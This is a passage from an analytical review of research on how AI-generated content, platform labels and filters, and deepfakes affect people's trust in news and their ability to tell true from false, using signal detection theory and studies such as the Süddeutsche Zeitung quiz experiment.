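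Filtering by known source can also hurt honest newcomers, who have no reputation and lose readers if everyone responds to easily produced text by reading only familiar sources.

### An experiment with AI credibility scores

Cues matter only if people use them. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people recruited online to rate 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for their willingness to share them. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw no credibility information. The second saw labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies news by political leaning, and the third saw the same labels reversed. The fourth saw ChatGPT's rating of each headline as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. The researchers also randomly varied the number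 of likes, shares and comments on each headline.

The popularity figures made no significant difference to perceived accuracy (p = 0.19) or willingness to share (p = 0.07). Hoq and colleagues suggest that such counts may seem arbitrary outside a familiar platform. The figures represented strangers' reactions, so the result doesn't extend to endorsement by friends. The experiment also showed participants every headline, so it couldn't test whether people are more likely to notice popular posts.

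The article's title overstates the finding about institutions. GroundNews labels raised average accuracy ratings the most, with ChatGPT close behind. But ChatGPT raised willingness to share the most and influenced people of different politics more evenly, whereas participants tended to discount GroundNews labels on headlines from the other side. A label about political leaning also differs from a verdict on accuracy, so the experiment doesn't compare an institution with an AI system doing the same job.

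Participants in the study by Hoq and colleagues gave much higher accuracy ratings to headlines that ChatGPT had called accurate than to those it had called inaccurate. Some of this gap probably reflects the headlines themselves, since those ChatGPT called accurate may have looked more plausible anyway. More importantly, a general rise in accuracy ratings is a change in response bias, and whether the scores improved discernment depends on how often ChatGPT was right. Readers also need a reason to believe that a credibility score is authentic. Anyone can paste a badge reading "checked by AI" into a picture, so the score needs a known source, such as the platform itself.

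### Filters that platforms offer

Users can leave some of the filtering to the platform. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Of these, 25 applied existing bans, such as those on impersonation and scams, to AI-generated material, and 18 had policies on disclosing or labelling it. Only four (DeviantArt, Medium, Pinterest and Pixiv) described ways to tailor how much of it appeared in a user's feed. Stack Overflow and Yelp prohibited AI-generated answers and reviews. The study covers written policies, and enforcement may differ.

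More controls have appeared since. *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* (Egbon, 2026), a November guide on Engadget, distinguishes sites that offer filtering tools from those where users must make a dedicated effort to block such content. *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a new parental control. *Reduce AI Content in Your TikTok Feed Using the New Slider Tool* (Make Tech Easier) explains how to use TikTok's slider, and *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) suggests workarounds for YouTube.

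| Platform | What a user can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | Turn down AI content in recommendations; parents can control it for teenagers | Works only on images that Pinterest recognises as AI |
| TikTok | Move a slider to see less AI content | Reduces AI content gradually and can't block all of it |
| LinkedIn | Mark a post as "seems like AI slop" | Records one user's impression of one post |
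| Medium | Choose "show less" on an AI-written story | The reader must come across the story first |
| Substack | Scan a post or comment with Pangram's detector | The reader must request each scan |
| YouTube | Pay for Premium to avoid AI-generated adverts, or limit time on Shorts | Neither option filters AI videos from the feed |

Several of these tools require the attention they are meant to save. Someone who scans every Substack comment, for example, is no longer filtering by a quick cue. Li and Banks also cite research suggesting that buttons such as "Not interested" often seem ineffective to users. They describe Facebook's position as treating AI-generated and human-made content alike and letting each user's reactions decide, which leaves the filtering to the user. Henry Ajder, who has studied deepfakes since 2018, warned in a guide carried by Sentinel Colorado that removing AI slop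 entirely is "incredibly difficult".

LinkedIn has published the clearest result. In July 2026 it added a "seems like AI slop" button, after critical reporting by the technology site that published *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button*. More than a million people clicked it in the first two weeks, according to Rogelberg, or about one in 1,300 registered users. The company's product chief also said that views of what LinkedIn classifies as slop had fallen 40% from a few weeks earlier.

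The improvement may not be due to the button. The same executive also announced new and improved classifiers for slop and other low-quality posts, as PetaPixel's *‘Seems Like AI Slop’ Button Added to LinkedIn* (2026) reports, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects. LinkedIn also decides what counts as slop, so the figure leaves out posts that its classifiers miss. According to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, the company wants to filter by quality more than by origin, suppressing generic AI posts while leaving room for valuable ones written with AI. But users who click the button are relying on an impression, and some will flag people who write like a language model.

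### What an unlabelled post implies

When platforms label only some AI-generated posts, users cannot assume that a post without a label is not AI-generated. LeeYouk and Karahalios summarise an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded test files with standard AI markers to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the files. In a separate sample of high-risk subjects, 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified had a platform label.

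Suppose 20 of every 100 posts are AI-generated, and that platforms label 61% of those and never label a human-made post by mistake. About 12 posts get a label, leaving eight AI posts among 88 without one. An unlabelled post then has a 9% chance of being AI-generated, down from 20% before the user looked for a label. If platforms label only 33%, the chance is 14%. With AI share *a* and label coverage *c*, the formula is:

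AI share of unlabelled posts = *a*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *a*·*c*)

A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a person made the post, and it is weaker still for manipulated messages. The formula treats all AI posts as equally likely to get a label, but someone who wants to mislead can avoid disclosure and remove the file's embedded markers by taking a screenshot. Suppose five of the 20 AI posts are deceptive and unlabeled, while platforms label 12 of the 15 honest ones. A user who hides every labeled post sees 88 posts, five of them deceptive, so the deceptive share rises from 5% to 5.7%. A setting that reduces AI content can have the same effect if it relies mainly on disclosure, although a good classifier could lower the deceptive share instead.

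People may also read too much into a missing label. When some false headlines carry fact-checking warnings, those without one seem more accurate, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues that found something similar for AI labels. The labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images. But participants also used the picture's origin to judge whether the claim was true, so they became more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims with labelled generated ones.

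A label's wording can reduce this confusion. Wittenberg and colleagues, whose work LeeYouk and Karahalios also review, distinguish process labels, which describe how an item was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts. Platforms disagree on what a process label covers. Gao and colleagues found that only nine of the 40 platforms defined AI-generated content. TikTok's definition includes anything modified by machine learning, while Pixiv's requires AI to have done all or most of the work. A photograph lightly retouched with AI could therefore need a label on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

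### Crediting as a trust signal

In November 2026, LeeYouk and Karahalios presented a prototype feed with a more detailed form of disclosure. A creator who posts an image states which AI techniques they used and why, and can mark the altered regions and attach the original picture. Viewers can open these details or blur the altered regions. Each creator's profile also shows how many of their posts involve AI and how many of those they disclosed. This history is meant to be a more credible signal than a declaration alone, which takes little effort, because a long, consistent record is hard to imitate.

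Fifteen creators and fifteen viewers tested the system with images related to the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers saw three posts with fully generated images, three with AI-edited images and three with originals. On a five-point scale, they later gave average credibility ratings of 1.5 to a fully generated example, 2.3 to an edited one and 4.3 to an original. Viewers could be comfortable with a disclosure and still distrust the image, which seems sensible because being open about fabricating a scene gives people no reason to believe it. For a generated image of a world leader, average comfort with the disclosure was 3.5, but average trust in the image's authenticity was 1.7.

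The results on trust in creators were more encouraging. Fourteen of the 15 viewers said the profile information influenced how much they trusted posts, and 11 found it helpful for judging a creator's reputation. But these are the impressions of a few people in an artificial task, and without a comparison group, they can't show that crediting works better than ordinary labels.

The creators' records also had many errors. Nine of the 15 attached a supposed source to an image that came with no original picture, and one selected "audio cleanup" for three still images. Seven found crediting time-consuming, while 11 thought that the effort added credibility. But effort is a good sign of credibility only if deceivers have to make it too, and a model could easily write a plausible prompt history for a fake. An account's long record is harder to fake, if someone checks the entries.

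The prototype's automatic detector was too weak to do this. In a test with 100 genuine photographs and 100 AI-edited versions, it caught 35 of the edited images and wrongly flagged six of the genuine ones. Of the 159 images it passed, 65 were AI-edited, so a notice that it had found no AI would have lowered the chance that an image was AI-edited only from 50% to 41%.

### News overload and avoidance

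If filtering becomes too tiring or unreliable, people can withdraw. Tian surveyed 358 social media users in China about whether they felt overloaded by news, avoided it, filtered it and felt a need for it. People who reported more overload also reported more avoidance and filtering, but the direct links were weak. With the other factors in the model held constant, a respondent one standard deviation higher in overload was 0.23 standard deviations higher in avoidance and 0.30 higher in filtering.

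Tian also tested whether media literacy moderated, or changed the strength of, the links from the need for news to filtering and avoidance. It didn't change the link with filtering, but the link with avoidance was stronger among people who rated their media literacy higher. This runs against the hope that media literacy keeps people engaged, although skilled readers may give up sooner on a feed full of poor reporting. Tian didn't test whether media literacy alters the effect of overload.

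The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether overload or avoidance came first. Anxiety could also cause both. Some of the association may come from the questionnaire itself, because people who tend to agree with statements will score high on every scale. Answers about overload and need for news had a correlation of 0.74, so respondents may hardly have distinguished the two. The participants were the people easiest to reach, and nearly two thirds were between 20 and 30. Tian published the survey in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show whether AI-generated content makes people withdraw.

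### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Campante and colleagues addressed that question more directly with a randomised experiment at Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. One of the four researchers works there. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper emailed subscribers an invitation to take a short quiz and invited a small fraction of website visitors through a pop-up window. A total of 17,199 people took part, 94% of them subscribers.

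The treatment group had to pick out AI-generated images from three pairs of pictures. The control group saw similar pictures, all real, and had to name the countries where they were taken. Both quizzes took about four minutes, but the treatment group got 28% of the answers right, against 88% in the control group. The experiment therefore tested what happens when people discover that they can't recognise fakes. It did not expose them to false news or to a larger volume of messages.

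The AI quiz increased people's worry about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also slightly reduced their trust in every outlet and platform on the list, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, whose average trust score was about 0.02 lower than the control group's 2.91 out of 3. The 2026 slides report an overall fall in trust of 0.05 standard deviations, but the abstract of Campante and colleagues' 2025 working paper reports 0.1. The regression table for the combined trust index supports the larger figure, which is still small.

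Despite this, the treatment group read more of the newspaper. Among the roughly 6,000 participants whose browsing the researchers could follow, those who had taken the AI quiz made about 2.5% more daily visits relative to the control group over the first three days. The difference then shrank and was no longer statistically significant for days six to ten alone. The extra visits went mainly to politics and economics, with no increase for sport.

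The difference in subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, roughly 2.9% of the treatment group had cancelled, compared with 4.1% of the control group, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 2.1). The newspaper kept one extra subscriber for every 84 people who took the quiz. Campante and colleagues estimate that this higher retention would be worth €456,000 a year.

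Their explanation is that people can trust a source less and still value it more. In their model, readers want accurate reports, and AI fakes make every outlet's reports less certain, but a trustworthy outlet limits the damage by checking its material. Suppose the uncertainty of a careful newspaper's reports rises from 1 to 1.5, while a careless rival's rises from 4 to 6. The newspaper is less reliable than before, but its advantage over the rival has grown from 3 to 4.5. Readers who know this have a reason to visit it more often. The results fit the model, although the experiment didn't test whether readers reasoned this way.

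The findings also fit the idea that a known source becomes more useful as other cues fail. People who found the quiz hard increased their visits, while those who found it easier showed no measurable increase. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the researchers didn't assign difficulty at random. In the control group, where the quiz had nothing to do with AI, finding it hard made no difference to visits.

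Almost all the participants already paid for this newspaper and trusted it nearly as much as the scale allowed, so the result doesn't show that fear of fakes generally brings people back to the news. The extra visits came from the paper's heavy readers, while light readers, who are closer to withdrawing, didn't change their behaviour. Campante and colleagues tracked visits to only one newspaper, so they can't tell whether participants read more news in total or moved their reading from elsewhere. A person with no trusted outlet might respond to the same quiz by avoiding news altogether.

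The change in attitudes may not last either. A survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no significant difference between treatment and control groups in concern or trust. The researchers list this among their longer-run results, which suggests the effect had worn off, but they used a different sample, so the results are only roughly comparable.

The same team has since run a larger trial with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). The team planned to email a third of them an article that teaches readers to spot deepfake videos and includes a practice quiz. Another third would get a link to an ordinary story, and the rest would get no email. This design can separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of getting any email from the newspaper. The article also gives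 readers some help with recognising fakes, whereas the first quiz mostly showed them how badly they did. The trial ended in October 2025, and its registry entry, last updated that month, contains no results.

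## Whether volume makes people worse at telling true news from false

If false items multiply in a feed, people who keep reading it may end up with more false beliefs because their judgement has got worse, or because they have more false items to judge. Better training might improve their judgement, but it can't change what the feed contains.

### Measuring discernment and response bias

Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying uncertain decisions, separates the two possibilities. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to distinguish three reasons people believe false information: a poor ability to tell true from false, a general readiness to believe, and myside bias, which is a readiness to believe whatever suits one's own views.

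The theory assumes that every item gives the reader some impression of plausibility. True items seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader believes any item above a personal threshold. Let *H* be the share of true items that the reader believes and *F* the share of false items. Discernment is then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and response bias is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

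The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A reader who believes true and false items equally often has a *d′* of zero. A positive *c* means the reader leans towards disbelief, and a negative *c* towards belief.

Suppose an even-handed reader believes 70% of true items and 30% of false ones. The *z* values are 0.52 and −0.52, so *d′* is about 1.05 and *c* is 0. A more sceptical reader who believes 50% of true items and 15% of false ones has almost the same *d′*, about 1.04, but a *c* of 0.52. Subtracting the percentages would make the sceptic look less able, with a difference of 35 points rather than 40.

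Overall accuracy can mislead too. In a medical example from *When one graph judgment leads to another*, cholesterol has risen in eight of ten patients. One doctor spots seven of the eight and wrongly reports a rise in one of the other two, so eight of ten judgements are correct. A doctor who reported a rise for every patient would also be correct eight times, without any skill.

### How the mix of items affects beliefs

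The same reader can end up with a very different share of false beliefs depending on the feed. The table shows the results for the two readers when each sees 2,000 items.

| Reader | False items seen | True items believed | False items believed | False share of what the reader believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 100 (5%) | 1,330 | 30 | 2% |
| Even-handed | 1,000 (50%) | 700 | 300 | 30% |
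| Sceptical | 100 (5%) | 950 | 15 | 1.6% |
| Sceptical | 1,000 (50%) | 500 | 150 | 23% |

The last column is *bF* / (*bF* + (1 − *b*)*H*), where *b* is the share of all items that are false. The false share of what the even-handed reader accepts rises from 2% to 30%, even though the reader's ability to tell true from false hasn't changed. For the sceptic, it is 23% instead of 30%, but the sceptic also rejects half of the true items.

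Scepticism is an especially poor trade-off when false items are rare. In the feed with 5% false items, the sceptic avoids 15 false beliefs but gives up 380 true ones, or about 25 for each false belief avoided. In the feed that is half false, the sceptic gives up 1.3 true beliefs for each false one avoided. Most people's feeds are probably much closer to the first, since the average internet user sees very little misinformation.

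### How well people judge news headlines

Real readers do fairly well at telling true news from false in tests. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, combined 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of those results, participants rated true news as more accurate than fact-checked false news. The average gap was 1.12 standard deviations. Participants also made larger errors on true news than on false news, by 0.32 standard deviations, so they leaned slightly towards disbelief. These figures are based on average ratings, but the findings held when Pfänder and Altay calculated *d′* and *c* for the studies with suitable data.

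Political loyalty affected response bias more than discernment. People told true headlines from false ones about equally well whichever side the headlines favoured, but they were much more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other side (a difference of 0.78 standard deviations). This fits Gawronski and colleagues' description of myside bias.

The general tendency to disbelieve headlines may come partly from how the tests are run. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* describes two experiments by Luo and colleagues in which half the headlines were real, but participants marked only 44.6% as real in one and 40% in the other. People who know that a researcher has planted false headlines are likely to look for them. Someone scrolling through a feed hasn't been warned and often isn't thinking about accuracy.

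The choice of false headlines matters even more. Most researchers take them from fact-checking sites. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* highlights three American papers whose researchers instead collected new headlines automatically and had people rate them soon after publication. Their 10,170 participants were worse than the overall average at telling true news from false, and they leaned towards belief. New claims are therefore harder to judge than the main result suggests. This is a concern with generative models, which can produce new claims much faster than anyone can check them. Only two of the 67 articles used false news that researchers had generated with AI.

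### Experiments that change the share of false headlines

Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2026), in *The news we use*, reviewed 881 psychological studies of fake news and found that researchers most often used equal numbers of real and fake items. This is convenient for statistics, but it shows participants far more false news than most people see. An experiment with a single mix also can't show what happens when the mix changes.

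Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, varied the share of false headlines that people saw. In two online experiments, 2,735 people in the United States rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. Depending on the group, 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% of the headlines were false. Participants gave 49,158 ratings in total, or about 18 each, so the number of false headlines per person ranged from about three to about 15.

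People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones didn't change, but they became more overconfident about it. The result on discernment is reassuring, but the extra falsehoods could still do harm. If participants had judged like the even-handed reader above, false headlines would have made up 8% of what they believed in the group that saw the fewest and 68% in the group that saw the most.

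The 2023 preprint of *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* had a title ending in "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment", but the published title ends in "Fuels Overconfidence". In the preprint, participants were more likely to call true news false than to call false news true, especially when a higher proportion of the headlines were false. With discernment unchanged, that would be a shift in response bias. The published version instead reports that the proportion of false headlines had no effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were. Both versions have the same number of participants, so the change presumably comes from the analysis, not new data. The experiments are therefore good evidence that false headlines reduce trust in the news in general, but weak evidence that they make people doubt each headline more.

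Someone may tell a researcher that the media are unreliable and still judge the next headline on its merits. *Misinformation in action*, which combined repeated surveys with records of people's online behaviour, also linked exposure to fake news with lower trust in mainstream media among supporters of both American parties. People who already distrust the media may seek out such material, so this study alone couldn't show which came first. The experiments are evidence that exposure lowers trust, at least over a single sitting.

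Overconfidence could do harm later. Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, found that three in four Americans overestimated their ability to recognise false news relative to other people. The quarter who did worst placed themselves, on average, at about the 63rd percentile. In the whole sample, 6.5% visited a false news site, and highly overconfident people were about six percentage points more likely to do so than the least overconfident. They were also more willing to like or share false stories. These are correlations, and a smaller second survey didn't find the link with visits, but they suggest one way a feed full of falsehoods could do harm without making anyone worse at telling true news from false.

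### Intuitions that fit a mostly true world

In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Reed Orchinik and colleagues report clearer evidence of a shift in response bias. They showed people feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines, first in a large survey experiment and then in a replication with incentives. Participants made more mistakes, and made them faster, on whichever type was rarer. They were more likely to accept a false headline after seeing many true ones, and to reject a true headline after seeing many false ones.

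Lower discernment would normally produce more mistakes on both types of headline. Orchinik and colleagues found fewer mistakes on the common type, as a change in threshold would produce. They explain the pattern with a computational model in which intuitions work like Bayesian priors, which are estimates of how likely something is before examining the evidence. The speed of the mistakes fits this account, because people who already expect a true headline need little time to accept one.

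Such intuitions can be sensible. In a feed with 5% false items, someone who believed everything would be wrong about one item in 20. The even-handed reader, who tries to judge each item, would be wrong about six in 20. In the signal detection model, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

*c* = ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)) / *d′*

where *b* is again the share of items that are false. For a reader with a *d′* of 1.05 and a feed that is one-fifth false, the best *c* is −1.32. This reader should accept 97% of true items and 79% of false ones, and would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the even-handed reader.

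A threshold suited to one feed can lead to more false beliefs in another. In Orchinik (2024), *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, a master's thesis on the first experiment, people carried their intuitions into new environments. If the reader with a threshold of −1.32 kept it after moving to a feed that was half false, 45% of what they believed would be false, compared with 30% for the even-handed reader. The calculation describes an ideal reader, and real people may adapt less to the first feed or more quickly to the second. Still, a rapid increase in false content could do more damage than the same amount would once people had adjusted.

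Orchinik's results agree better with the preprint by Altay and colleagues than with the published version, so it is still unclear whether a few false headlines are enough to move people's thresholds. The mix of true and false items also affects how well media-literacy lessons work. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* cites a study in which lessons that promoted either scepticism or trust worked best when true and false items were equally common. When 75% of the items were true, which is closer to ordinary conditions, a lesson that promoted both worked best.

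### Judging headlines in six seconds

Higher volume can also leave less time for each item. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of having less time in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. Their 760 American participants, all Republicans or Democrats, judged 16 true and 16 false headlines that looked like Facebook posts. Half had no time limit, and the other half had six seconds per headline and lost a small bonus if they were late. The median answer had taken 6.9 seconds in a pilot without a limit, so the time pressure was fairly mild.

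With a time limit, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%. For headlines that participants hadn't seen before, estimated discernment, on the same scale as *d′*, fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, with a *c* of about 0.39 without the limit and 0.34 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Hurrying therefore made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, without making them noticeably more inclined to believe or doubt headlines overall.

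The loss in discernment is modest. If half the items in a feed were false, a reader with no bias toward judging items true or false would believe a set of items that was 24% false with a *d′* of 1.44, and 28% false with a *d′* of 1.17. If 5% of the feed were false, the figures would be 1.6% and 2.0%. Raising the false share of the feed from 5% to 50% has a far larger effect than taking away this much time.

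Tighter time limits or distractions might have a larger effect. Sultan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues in which people first judged each headline within seven seconds while doing a second mental task, then reconsidered it without either constraint. Their second answers were more accurate, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines. They didn't believe more true ones, so the extra thought seems to have improved discernment and made them a little more sceptical.

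Sultan and colleagues link time pressure to information overload, but their participants had to answer every question. Users of a real feed can skip most posts and spend half a minute on one that interests them. Doubling the number of posts may therefore change which posts they judge rather than halve the time they spend judging each one.

### AI-made and false are different judgements

In experiments on AI-generated content, participants often judge whether a person or a machine made an item. Since AI-generated items can be true and human-made ones false, a high *d′* on this task doesn't guarantee a high *d′* for telling true items from false ones.

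Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, asked readers whether they believed what they read, not whether AI or a person had written it. In June 2023, 1,601 people in Spain and the United Kingdom each read three short items based on false stories about electric cars, gender definitions and COVID-19 vaccines. ChatGPT had written half of the items and people the rest. Overall, authorship made no significant difference to how much readers trusted the items, although it did matter for some combinations of topic and stance. The topic and the reader's age, gender and politics also affected trust.

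In 2023, a machine could therefore already write false stories about as convincingly as people could, and current models are much stronger. But the participants read no true stories, so the experiment couldn't measure how well they told true news from false. It also doesn't show the effect of volume, because AI-written falsehoods that are no more persuasive than human ones can still add to false beliefs by becoming a larger share of what people see.

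### How well people recognise AI-generated images, video and text

In recent studies, people's accuracy at recognising AI images ranged from near chance to very good. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) had 1,664 adults judge 20 portraits each between August 2025 and January 2026. The AI portraits came from models available in July 2025, and participants were right 85.2% of the time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found an average accuracy of 54% among 165 users.

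Pavão chose 120 images for their difficulty, including AI pictures from Midjourney. Kim and Kim used AI recreations of real portraits and gave participants four practice trials with feedback. Both percentages depend on the images the researchers chose, so neither is a general measure of how well people detect AI images.

The ability to spot AI-generated portraits also varies with age. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up analysis of the portrait data, reports an average accuracy of 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for those in their sixties. Response bias was close to zero at every age, so older participants were worse at telling the images apart, not just more trusting. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age on phones, compared with 0.2 on computers.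 People who felt more confident about spotting AI portraits tended to be better at it, whereas confidence and skill were barely related in Lyons and colleagues' study of headlines.

AI-generated video has become harder to tell from real video. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, collected five-second clips of people speaking in public and AI versions from seven recent video generators. They showed the clips without sound to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, and mixed in older kinds of deepfake for comparison. The table gives *d′*, calculated from the published percentages, where *H* is the share of real items that people called real and *F* is the share of AI items they called real.

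| Material | Real items called real | AI items called AI | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits from July 2025 models | 85.7% | 84.7% | 2.1 |
| Older face-swap and face-animation videos | 75.5% | 74.5% | 1.3 |
| DF26, all generators | 76.0% | 52.6% | 0.8 |
| DF26, Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.5% | 1.4 |
| DF26, LTX 2.3 starting from a real frame | 76.0% | 25.2% | 0.04 |

The volunteers showed more discernment than Shykula and colleagues suggest when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance. They called only 24% of the real videos fake, so they were more than twice as likely to say "fake" when the video was one, though they tended to accept videos as real. They called 25.2% of the LTX clips fake, practically the same rate as for real footage, so they could not tell those clips from real ones. An openly available model had made the LTX clips from the first frame of a real video. Sound or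 a longer clip might have made the fakes easier to detect.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country study in which people often scored at or below chance when asked to tell AI-generated images, audio and text from those made by humans.

Groups may do better than individuals. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit community whose members work together to determine whether an item is AI-generated. It also cites an experiment in which three kinds of training made people better at detecting synthetic faces, though the faces came from an older type of generator. Both approaches take more effort than the quick glance most posts receive.

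AI models now outperform people on the portrait task. Kim and colleagues found that gpt-5.6-sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, reached 92.8% accuracy. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 identified every AI portrait but also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. In a feed where AI portraits were rare, those false positives would outnumber the correct flags. If 50 of 1,000 portraits were AI-generated, the model would flag all 50 along with about 216 real photographs, so 81% of its flags would be wrong. By the same calculation, about a quarter of gpt-5.6-sol's flags would be wrong, and it would miss six or seven of the 50 AI portraits.

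### The liar's dividend as a response bias

The liar's dividend is the benefit people gain by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-generated. It only requires viewers to become less willing to believe videos in general, even if they can tell real videos from fake ones as well as before.

Volunteers in the DF26 study accepted 76% of real videos and about 47% of AI ones. If repeated warnings about deepfakes raised *c* by 0.5 and left *d′* at 0.8, people would accept 58% of real videos and 29% of AI ones. Belief in both real and fake videos would fall by 18 percentage points, and the drop in belief in real ones would help a politician filmed taking a bribe.

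Poor discernment makes the denial more plausible. If 1% of such videos were fake, a viewer who judged one to be real would have less than a 1% chance of being wrong. If 20% were fake, the chance would be about 13%, though it would be under 2% for a viewer with a *d′* of 3 and no response bias. The dividend therefore grows as fakes become more common and harder to recognise, even if nobody has faked the video being denied. It can be reduced by evidence from outside the video, such as other witnesses or a trusted newspaper that has checked the original file.

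Several findings suggest that thresholds move this way. In the Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment, a quiz that showed readers how bad they were at recognising AI images slightly lowered their trust in every news source listed. Pfänder and Altay cite evidence that media-literacy tips, fact-checking and educational games can reduce belief in true news as well as false news, and they recommend that researchers test both. But none of these studies tested what happens when someone denies a genuine recording, so they can't show how large the liar's dividend is in a real scandal.

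### What the experiments varied

Claims that AI-generated content overwhelms people's judgement often rest on experiments that changed something other than the amount of content.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and colleagues | Mix: 17% to 83% false headlines | Less trust and more overconfidence; no change in discernment |
| Orchinik and colleagues | Mix: mostly true or mostly false feeds | More mistakes on the rarer type |
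| Sultan and colleagues | Time: six seconds or no limit | Lower discernment; no clear change in response bias |
| Song and colleagues | Author: ChatGPT or a person | No overall difference in trust |
| Shykula and colleagues | Source of the videos | Recognition ranged from fairly good to none |

None of these experiments varied the total amount of content while keeping the mix and the time per item the same, and none varied the volume of AI-generated content. Everyone who tested LeeYouk and Karahalios's prototype feed saw the same mix of posts. Any claim that the volume of AI-generated content affects how well people tell true news from false is therefore an inference from experiments on the mix of content and the time per item.

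Researchers could test this directly by giving people ten minutes with a feed of 20, 100 or 500 posts, keeping the proportion of false posts constant and separately varying how many were AI-generated. Participants would need to be free to skip posts, as they are on their phones. The researchers could record which posts people read, then ask them whether those posts and the ones they skipped were true. If *d′* for the posts people read stayed the same as the feed grew, but a larger proportion of those posts were false, the harm would come from filtering rather than worse judgement.

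## Sharing without reading

On most social networks, a link appears as a preview with a headline, a picture and a line or two of description. Users can share the link without opening it, so an article can reach thousands of feeds through people who have read none of its text. On Facebook, most shared links seem to be shared this way.

### Shares without clicks on Facebook

S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Penn State University, and his colleagues analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 for *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. About 75% of forwarded links were shared without the user opening them first. The New Jersey Institute of Technology, where second author Eugene Cho Snyder works, puts the total at about 80 billion such shares in four years.

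Sundar's team also compared political links with nonpolitical ones, using a classifier trained on 8,000 hand-sorted titles and descriptions. Facebook's data divided users into five groups, from very liberal to very conservative, based on the media and political pages they followed. Politically extreme links and links that suited the user's own side received more shares without clicks, and partisans shared this way more than neutral users did. Perhaps people need less convincing when they agree with a headline. Partisans may also follow politics closely enough to know the story already.

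In 2017 and 2018, moderately and very liberal users accounted for most shares of political links that were made without clicking, but by 2020 very conservative users had overtaken them. Facebook may be as responsible for this change as its users. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) found two abrupt shifts in how Americans engaged with news between 2017 and 2020 and linked them to major updates of Facebook's feed ranking. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, another study of Facebook's data, found nearly identical monthly trends in very different countries, which also suggests that changes to the ranking drove them.

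The team separately examined 2,969 links that fact-checkers working with Facebook had identified as false. Users shared these over 41 million times without clicking, according to Penn State. Conservatives accounted for 76.94% of those shares and liberals for 14.25%. These percentages don't measure how often each group shared links without clicking. Between 76% and 82% of the false links came from conservative news sites, so conservatives probably shared more because more of the links appealed to them. Snyder warns that fact-checkers had examined only a small portion of the posts.

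The 41 million shares are about one in 2,000 of the 80 billion. Fact-checkers miss many false stories, so the actual proportion must be higher, but most of what people shared without clicking was probably not false.

### How Facebook counts them

The figures come from a dataset that Meta, Facebook's owner, prepared for outside researchers. Meta's *Private environment data tables* counts a share without click for each user who shared a post containing a link but did not click on the link. Researchers see only totals for each link, broken down by month, country, age, gender and political group. If 4,000 users shared a link and 3,000 of them never clicked on it, its rate of shares without clicks is 75%.

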